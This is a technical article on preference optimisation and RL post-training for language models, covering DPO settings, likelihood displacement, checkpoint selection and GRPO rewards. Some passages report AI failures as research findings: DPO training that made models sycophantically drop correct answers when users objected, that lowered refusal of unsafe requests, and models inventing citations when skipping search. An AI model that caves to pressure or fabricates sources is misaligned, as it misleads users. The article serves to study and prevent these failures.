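Experiments on Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, also show the value of contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The developers started with an older method, in which several models answer each prompt and a GPT model picks the best answer, and updated it with stronger models and a better judge. This brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. They then deliberately made the rejected answers worse.

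| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated models and GPT judge | 55.4 |
| + answers from weak models for every prompt | 56.3 |
| + lowest-scoring answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta-learning pairs alone | 57.6 |
| Delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Thomson's developers often used the second-best answer as the rejected one, which seems to contradict this advice. Their starting model was much larger, and they added an imitation loss, so the two results are not directly comparable. When they ranked answers by factual accuracy, they dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge might easily have got the order wrong.

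A large contrast between answers can also train the wrong behaviour if they differ in something besides quality. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in their chat and multi-turn data. The resulting model scored lower on maths tests that reward long answers, but the developers almost always preferred it when they tried the models themselves.

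### β, the learning rate and the number of passes

The original DPO paper used a default β of 0.1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes an early DPO run that mainly used 0.1 but also tried 0.3 and 0.5. Olmo 3 used a β of 5.0, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which copied Olmo 3's settings for its own runs.

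The gap between 0.1 and 5.0 is probably smaller than it looks, because the scale of β depends on whether the loss is normalised by length. Standard DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, while Thomson and Tülu 3 (an earlier model family from the institute behind Olmo) average them.

For two 50-token answers, averaging with a β of 5 gives exactly the same loss as summing with a β of 0.1. For two 500-token answers, it gives the same loss as summing with a β of 0.01. A developer who copies β from a published recipe therefore also has to copy whether the loss averages or sums.

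Averaging also stops long answers from dominating. If every token's log-ratio shifts by 0.01, the sum changes by 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by 5 for a 500-token one, but the average changes by 0.01 for both.

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is a reasonable starting point. Blank and colleagues list it for Olmo 3, with a short warm-up followed by a linear decrease. The 2023 run tried $10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The lowest gave the best validation loss, so a still lower rate might have done better. The rate is worth testing again for each new model and dataset, as the Olmo 3 developers did. It also interacts with β, because both affect how far the model moves from its reference in a run of fixed length.

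Offline training usually makes one pass through the data. In the 2023 experiment, the developers trained for up to three passes and measured the model every half pass. Validation loss was lowest and accuracy at ranking pairs was highest after the first full pass, but reward was slightly higher after half a pass. A model can get better at ranking other models' answers while its own answers stop improving, so validation loss alone is not enough to decide when to stop.

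### Adding an imitation loss

Many developers add an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that training also raises the probability of the preferred answer directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w)$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls how much the model copies. In Thomson's first DPO stage, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each dataset. They made it large for data with strict facts or formats, where there is one right answer to copy, and small or zero for style, helpfulness and refusing malicious requests, where many answers would do. They found that the weighted term also made training more stable.

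Olmo 3's failed imitation run is a reason to be cautious about a large $\alpha$, which could bring back the damage that DPO avoided if the preferred answers are no better than what the model has already learned from. Chen and colleagues skipped a separate SFT stage for a similar reason. Simple SFT quickly weakened their model's general skills, even when the data covered many subjects.

### When to stop

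The DPO loss does not indicate when to stop training. Because each pair usually has a single label, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, however wide it already is. Real quality can peak and then decline while the loss is still falling, and Tang and colleagues saw this over-optimisation in their offline runs.

Performance peaks at different points for different skills. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of delta-learning pairs, scores on AlpacaEval (chat) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data either did not help or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall. In a single pass, fewer pairs also means fewer updates, so the developers tuned dataset size alongside the learning rate.

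A developer can save several checkpoints, have each one answer the same prompts, and score the answers on every skill that matters. If maths is still improving while chat is getting worse, the developer has to decide which matters more. Ettinger and colleagues also questioned the leading checkpoints by hand before choosing one.

### Thomson's two stages

Thomson's developers split the offline work into two stages. The first used a broad mixture of data at moderate length. The second started from the resulting checkpoint and used research tasks, in which the model plans an investigation, searches for documents and writes a report. Examples in the second stage could be up to 64,000 tokens long.

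After the first stage, scores rose by 9.1% in multilingual tasks, 5.1% in reasoning and 4.5% in safety and values. Even though the mixture had been carefully optimised, scores fell by 2.9% in coding and 3.3% in writing. All of these are relative changes.

For the second stage, the developers recorded complete research sessions and cut them at important decisions. Several models then continued from each cut, so the two answers in a pair differed only in what came after it. If the pairs had compared whole sessions, the update would have treated even the good steps in the worse session as mistakes.

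The rule for choosing the better continuation depended on the decision:

- For planning the research and deciding what to look up, they preferred the continuation from the model that generally did better at such research, since they had no reliable automatic score for a single plan.
- For summarising documents and writing the report, a judge checked the claims against the sources, and the most accurate continuation won.
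- Where the model needed to search, a simple program rejected any continuation that answered without using a search tool. Models that skipped the search sometimes invented their citations.

A larger β and a lower learning rate than in the previous stage suit a specialised stage like this. Both limit how far the model moves, which helps it learn a narrow skill without losing the broad ones it has just gained.

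### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose two runs with $\beta=0.1$ produce these results for the same pair:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred answer | +0.5 | −2 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −1.5 | −6 |
| β × gap | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| DPO loss | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| Probability of the preferred answer | 1.65 times the original | 0.14 times the original |

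The loss depends only on the gap, so run B has the lower loss even though the preferred answer has lost 86% of its probability. That probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which might be better or worse. This fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. A developer who plots only the loss or the gap can easily miss it, but plotting the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately makes it easy to see.

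Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* how severe this problem can be with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", and the average probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39. Some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

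The cause is how the network represents words. Each word has an output vector, and the network makes a word more likely by moving its internal state in the direction of that vector. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. In a simplified example, the vectors lie on a line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +0.5. Moving the state by that amount changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −0.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The loss falls because "No" has gained relative to "Never", even though "Yes" has gained the most.

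For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over all tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means the two answers are more similar and there is more displacement. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data.

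The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a developer cannot find the risky pairs just by comparing the wording.

In their most serious example, DPO made models less safe even though it was used only to train them to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. These models are from 2024, but the mechanism does not depend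 on their age.

Collecting the model's own answers, as Tang and colleagues' results support, is therefore not enough if the two answers in a pair are nearly the same. One solution is to sample many answers and pair a good one with a clearly worse one, as *CroCo* does. Another is to filter the pairs, which worked for Razin and colleagues but meant discarding most of the dataset. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

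An imitation loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The two runs above show how it works. The imitation term adds $-0.5\alpha$ to run A's loss and $+2\alpha$ to run B's, ignoring a shared constant. Run A then has the lower total loss whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.034.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) instead proposes multiplying the rejected answer's reward by a number between 0 and 1, so that making this answer less likely lowers the loss by less. With a multiplier of 0.5, run A has a loss of 0.633 and run B has 0.644, so the order again reverses.

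Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to answers that are just as good, which Razin and colleagues think often happens in general instruction following. A falling curve is therefore a reason to read new answers from the model before deciding whether to change the run.

### When answers lose their format

Probability can also move to answers in an unusable format. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. An answer counted as valid only if it followed the exact format. The test used requests about vocal clarity, which were absent from training.

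| β | DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% valid | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute the DPO failures to format collapse. DPO can penalise only the errors in its dataset, so a model with a weak KL constraint can start producing new kinds of invalid answers. GRPO scores the model's own answers and gives invalid ones the lowest reward, so the model learns to avoid them.

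A larger β did not always help, since the larger DPO model fell to 10% at a β of 1.0. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a strong constraint can stop a model from learning the format. DPO also produced no valid answers at a β of 0. The loss at that value is always $\log 2$ and has no gradient, so this failure probably reflects how the untrained model responds to the short prompt used in these runs. In some of the other failures, too, the model may never have learned the format, rather than learned it and then lost it.

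A developer can tell whether invalid answers come from the starting model or from training by measuring the share of valid answers before training and at each checkpoint. If the share is low before training, a short round of SFT on correctly formatted answers should come first. If it starts high and falls during training, a larger β, a lower learning rate or an imitation loss is a better response.

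### When neutral pairs teach sycophancy

Some side effects can't be detected even by reading the data closely. Blank and colleagues found one in Olmo 3 when they measured sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. Each test began with a multiple-choice question that every model in the study had answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The rate is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong, across 1,000 questions for each message.

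| Model | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B after RLVR | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3 SFT model + DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT model + DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT model + imitation of the preferred answers | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 5.3% |
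| Tülu 3 SFT model + DPO on delta-learning pairs | 27.0% |

The rate for Olmo 3 more than doubled during DPO, and the online stage did not lower it. For Tülu 3, whose developers used a GPT judge and a varied pool of models, the rate fell at both stages. It rose only when Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on pairs that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote for the same prompts.

The delta-learning pairs were therefore the main cause. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%. The pairs always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, so DPO trained Olmo 3 towards the traits that set the larger model apart from the smaller one, including its greater tendency to back down. Six other preference losses raised the rate of backing down at least as much as DPO did.

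The difference in sycophancy between the two teachers matters more than how sycophantic the preferred one is. OLMo 2 32B had a sycophancy rate of 27.1%, twice that of Qwen3 32B. But when Blank and colleagues used it as the preferred teacher and OLMo 2 7B, with a rate of 46.4%, as the rejected one, the trained model's rate was 11.9%, slightly below that of the SFT model. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the results.

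The ratio does not fully explain the trained model's sycophancy. A model trained using two Llama teachers with similar rates, 26.3% for the preferred teacher and 24.2% for the rejected one, still gave in 21.9% of the time. A difference in the teachers' general ability may introduce some sycophancy, even when they score alike on this test.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the assistant wrongly backing down. By a judge model's ratings, preferred answers agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

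Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs without reducing the problem. They identified these pairs by comparing each pair's effect on the network's internal activity with the change caused by DPO. The influence seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, compared with 27.3% for 50,000 and 33.0% for 100,000. Stopping early reduces the effect, but AlpacaEval scores were still improving at 75,000 pairs, when the rate had already reached 31.1%.

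Changing the source of the answers worked better. GPT-judged pairs from a large pool of models raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, these pairs were almost as good for general performance as delta-learning pairs, averaging 57.4 against 57.6. Leaving out the delta-learning pairs would still lower general performance, since the two kinds together averaged 60.4. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut sycophancy to 0.6%, but it also trained the model to prefer the weaker teacher's answers, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%.

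The doubling applies only to challenges that did not suggest another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO left the rate almost unchanged. The test also forced the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not explain or defend their first answer. Blank and colleagues trained only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

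A developer who plans to use two fixed teachers can run this kind of test on both before generating any pairs. If the stronger teacher gives in much more often, using a different pair of teachers or a wider pool of models is safer than trying to clean the data afterwards. Asking the model the same questions before and after DPO will show whether the habit has carried over.

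## Checking the model before online training starts

An offline run usually produces several checkpoints. The one with the best average score can be a poor starting point for online RL, because a prompt gives GRPO no learning signal when all its answers earn the same score, even a high one.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A solves each problem on half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems.

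| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| Groups of eight with both correct and wrong answers | 99.2% | 0% |

Two models can have the same benchmark score even if GRPO could improve only one of them. Suppose model A gives a mix of correct and wrong answers to nearly every prompt, while model B's answers to any given prompt are either all correct or all wrong. GRPO could improve A on nearly every prompt, but B would get no learning signal.

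### Estimating pass@k and reward@k

Sampling exactly k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate of pass@k. A better way is to sample a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$, and work out how often a random subset of k would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of subsets in which every answer is wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed pass rate into $1-(1-c/n)^k$ would give 0.44, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. One set of $n$ answers is enough to estimate the whole curve from pass@1 to pass@n.

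Many RL tasks have graded scores instead of right and wrong answers. For Thomson, Chen and colleagues therefore used reward@k, the expected best reward among k answers. With the rewards sorted from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, the estimator is

$$\text{reward@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{n}w_i\,r_{(i)}\Big],\qquad w_i=\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of subsets of k answers in which $r_{(i)}$ is the highest reward. For rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, reward@1 is the mean, 0.5. The highest reward is 0.4 in one of the six pairs, 0.5 in two and 0.9 in three, so reward@2 is 0.68. If every reward is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as the pass@k formula.

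Pass@k and reward@k can both overstate a model's ability. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 0.99. A noisy judge inflates reward@k because the highest of several scores is often high by chance. If a judge's scores for equally good answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, reward@8 will be about 0.14 higher than reward@1. Scoring the same answers several times shows how large this effect is.

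Neither measure directly shows how often GRPO would have something to learn. The same counting argument gives an estimate for groups of size $g$:

$$\text{share of mixed groups}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\frac{\binom{c}{g}+\binom{n-c}{g}}{\binom{n}{g}}\right]$$

For a problem with 2 correct answers out of 16, about 77% of groups of eight would be mixed. The developer should take these measurements with the prompt format, tools and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) planned for RL. A score from always choosing the most likely token doesn't measure how much the answers will vary during RL.

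### How well pass@k predicts the result of RL

The best evidence is in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and tested each on seven maths benchmarks before and after RL. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure taken before RL and accuracy after RL. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both.

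| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was a reasonable guide, but it missed some important differences. For instance, SFT on the shortest examples raised scores quickly but led to weaker models after RL than SFT on random examples. Held-out loss also predicted the outcome well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, but only for models trained on the same dataset. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

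High pass@64 doesn't guarantee a good start, though. A model that solves each problem 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 0.96, but only about a third of its groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case in which pass@64 was little help in spotting a bad start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then ran GRPO from five checkpoints, with three random seeds each. Before RL, pass@64 was between 0.90 and 0.93 at all five checkpoints.

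| SFT epochs | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 was the worst starting point for RL, but the 33-point gap probably exaggerates the harm. When Aphale and Liu used 128 answers per problem to compare models before and after RL, pass@10 after RL was 0.597 for the one-epoch start and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch start. GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five starting points. With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the results after RL were close together and the ranking did not reverse.

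They explain the difference with a threshold. If a model's pass rate on a problem is below 0.083, more than half of its groups of eight will be all wrong. DeepSeek-Coder's average pass rate was at least four times that. But the worst Qwen checkpoint would also have passed this simple test, since it started at 0.187, and in one run it fell to 0.020 by step 200. An average can also hide the problem completely. Model B, for example, has a pass rate of 0.5 but no mixed groups.

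An advantage in pass@k can also disappear during RL. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, Shen (2026) prepared a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model for geometry problems in three ways. One was on-policy distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a larger model, and the other two were versions of SFT. Before RL, the distilled model had a pass@16 of 74.4, and the SFT models had 72.4 and 69.2. After GRPO, all three scored between 72.4 and 73.5. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

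None of the three studies prepared models with DPO, so their exact correlations and thresholds may not carry over to DPO checkpoints. Pass@k at a large k is still a more sensible basis for choosing a checkpoint than the average score alone, especially when used with the share of mixed groups.

### What DPO did to Thomson and Olmo 3

A DPO stage could raise the average score by making the model repeat one fairly good kind of answer and produce fewer of the better answers it used to give occasionally. Reward@1 would then rise while reward@k fell at larger k. Chen and colleagues tested for this before Thomson's online stage, using prompts from the planned RL tasks that had not been used in either DPO stage or in choosing the data mixture.

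The final DPO checkpoint had a higher reward@k than the model before DPO at every k tested, in all four groups of tasks: summarisation, varied expert questions, citation quality in research reports, and questions about the model's identity. The curves also kept rising with k, so the model still produced answers of differing quality that RL could compare. Because the prompts were held out, the higher scores are good evidence that the gain was not limited to the DPO data. They are weaker evidence about the result after RL, since an early advantage can fade, as it did in Shen's runs.

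Ettinger and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3's reasoning model. Surprisingly, although the model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, meaning that its probabilities were less spread out, its pass@k was higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 for k up to 32. The two sets together contain only 60 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the common view that falling entropy means a model has less left to learn from.

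### Why entropy alone is a poor guide

For a single choice among options with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Developers usually average it over the tokens of sampled answers. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a problem and only the first is correct:

| | Correct | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Wrong 3 | Entropy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
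| Two wrong answers removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.996 |
| Correct answer removed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Training halves the entropy in both cases, but it makes the model a better starting point for RL in one case and an unusable one in the other. Entropy measures how varied the answers are, not whether any of them is good, and it includes differences in wording that don't affect the reward.

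In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a checkpoint's entropy before RLVR can be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. They prepared checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with either SFT or on-policy distillation, using the same 14-billion-parameter teacher. The two groups began RLVR with similar accuracy and overlapping entropy. After 260 steps, the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1% on maths and science tests, and the SFT models between 33.4% and 36.8%. Some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than distilled checkpoints but finished behind them.

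The average score was the right guide for their distilled checkpoints, since the most accurate one before RL was also the best after it. Later checkpoints had already lost accuracy, and RL recovered only part of the loss.

Some evidence supports entropy as a predictor of results after RL. In Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, checkpoints with lower entropy generally did worse after RL. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a modified form of SFT left the model with higher entropy than ordinary SFT did, and the model improved more slowly at first in RL but finished ahead. But Aphale and Liu's 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than their 1.9- and 2.9-epoch checkpoints and did worse than both. Very low entropy is a good reason to check the share of mixed groups, but not enough to reject a checkpoint.

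### Choosing prompts for the new checkpoint

DPO changes which prompts are useful for RL. If the SFT model solved a problem in three of eight attempts and the DPO model solves it every time, the model has nothing left to learn from that problem. The developer should therefore estimate pass rates again using the checkpoint from which RL will start.

For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that the starting checkpoint solved in at least six of eight attempts (a pass rate above 62.5%). This limit is strict, because a prompt with a true pass rate of 75% would still give a mixed group 90% of the time. It makes more sense for a long run, in which the model would soon master such prompts. Other developers also set a lower limit, keeping only prompts with pass rates from 20% to 80%. Aphale and Liu kept prompts with 1 to 14 correct answers out of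 16.

Small samples make these filters imprecise. If the model's true pass rate on a prompt is 50%, which is ideal for GRPO, there is a 14% chance that it will get six or more of eight answers right and the prompt will be filtered out. If the true pass rate is 5%, there is a 66% chance that all eight answers will be wrong. It is therefore worth sampling more answers before discarding a prompt as hopeless, and the developer can set the hardest prompts aside to test again later in the run. Some failures will come from faulty reference answers or broken tests, which training cannot fix.

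Partial credit can make hard prompts usable. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps with a reward for each test its program passed, then switched to a reward only for passing them all. It improved faster and more steadily than a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

The estimates used to filter prompts don't always have to come from the model being trained. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL from the SFT checkpoint worked about equally well with prompts filtered by the SFT model or the DPO model. To save time, they reused the smaller model's filtered prompts for the 32-billion-parameter model and relied on the training system to replace groups with identical scores. Careful filtering saves rollouts, but replacing these groups during training can make up for a rough filter.

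### Choosing the reference model

If the online stage has a KL penalty, the developer must decide whether to measure it from the SFT model or the DPO checkpoint. In the exact solution of the shared objective, the best policy depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. With the SFT model as the reference, the DPO stage therefore gives RL a different starting point but leaves its ideal end point unchanged. With the DPO checkpoint as the reference, the end point includes what DPO taught:

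$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{DPO}}}+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the implicit reward from the offline stage. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give a clear or a rambling solution to a problem, and DPO raises the probability of the clear one to 80%. Both solutions are correct, so a checker gives them the same reward. A penalty measured from the SFT model pulls the clear solution's probability back to 50%, while one measured from the DPO checkpoint keeps it at 80%.

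The DPO checkpoint is therefore the natural reference model when the offline stage taught something that the online reward does not measure. Neither Olmo 3 nor Thomson used a KL penalty in the online stage, so neither needed a reference model for it. Ettinger and colleagues report that dropping the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Without it, however, nothing in the objective preserves the habits the model learned during DPO, so the developer has to track them separately.

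### Comparing the candidates

Sampling many answers from every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, but the DPO training curves can narrow the choice. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings for a tool-using agent. Checking whether the preferred answers had become more likely than under the reference model was a better guide to good checkpoints than checking the margin between preferred and rejected answers or the accuracy at ranking them. Tests also need the same prompt that the model will receive in use. In the same paper, a model trained without the tool instructions that it later received scored 0.296, down from 0.349 before training.

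The SFT checkpoint belongs in the comparison too, since skipping DPO is always an option. If the DPO checkpoint has a higher reward@k than the SFT checkpoint at every k, as Thomson's did, it is the clear choice. If its reward@k is higher at k = 1 but lower at k = 16, DPO may have removed good answers along with bad ones, and an earlier DPO checkpoint might be a better compromise.

Answer length is worth checking separately because RL runs cap the number of tokens. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues found that RL was steadier and produced a better final model when it started from a DPO checkpoint trained to be concise than from a higher-scoring one that wrote longer answers. They suspect that the shorter answers made better use of the 7-billion-parameter model's 8,000-token limit.

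If two candidates are still close, the most direct test is a trial RL run from each. The model that improves fastest at first may not finish ahead, as the slow start in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows, so the trial should not be too short.

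## Running the online stage

After choosing a checkpoint and a set of prompts, a developer still has to choose a reward, an algorithm and a few settings for the online run. Four recent runs show where developers agree and differ on these choices. The most aggressive is the first RL run of Limite, a one-billion-parameter maths model that Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Limite 1B*.

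| | Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B | Limite, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Modified GRPO | Modified GRPO | Modified GRPO |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 64 | 128 | 32 |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Greatest age of rollouts | Current model | 1 update | 8 updates | About 38 updates |

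### The reward

When a program can check the result, a verifiable reward is usually the better choice because it takes little compute and is harder to exploit. It still needs correct reference answers, since a wrong one rewards mistakes and penalises sound reasoning. For part of Limite's data, a language model wrote each problem, a claimed answer and a program to solve it. Prignano and colleagues ran the program separately and kept the problem only if its output matched the claimed answer.

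Open-ended tasks need a judge, and Chen and colleagues designed Thomson's judge rewards to prevent easy shortcuts. For reasoning and drafting, the judge scores four to six separate criteria, and the reward is their geometric mean, so fluent writing can't make up for a very low mark on substance. A response that isn't the kind of document the user asked for gets zero, however well written. For research reports, the judge splits the text into claims and checks them against the cited sources. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1 and a contradicted one 0.

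A judge may also score the same answer differently each time. Before using a judge in training, Thomson's developers have it score several answers to each prompt several times, then calculate a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}-1$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{group}}$ is the variance of single scores across different answers to one prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for the same answer. If these are 0.05 and 0.04, four fifths of the variance in scores across answers is noise, and the SNR is 0.5. A judge that scores at random has an expected SNR² of zero. The developers found that the SNR helped to predict whether a reward would improve during RL. Because a judge can consistently give high scores to the wrong things, they also compared its scores with human experts' preferences.

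Noise does more harm when the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as Thomson's does. Suppose four equally good answers get scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. After the division, the highest and lowest scores get advantages of 1.4 and −1.4, the same as if the scores had been 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. Thomson's developers keep the division because their tasks use different reward scales, and the tasks with the widest spread would otherwise dominate the update. Olmo 3's rewards all run from 0 to 1, and its developers omit the division.

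### The algorithm

GRPO is a reasonable default, but most recent recipes change its clipping rule. Olmo 3 lets a token's probability rise by 27.2% or fall by 20% before clipping applies. The higher upper limit helps rare tokens, which a limit on relative change restricts most. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, whereas a token at 0.90 can rise to 1. Limite's developers think this imbalance may discourage exploration and contribute to entropy collapse. They use a rule from the DPPO algorithm to limit the absolute change in probability to 0.15 instead, so the rare token could rise to 0.16.

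Thomson uses group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which calculates one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

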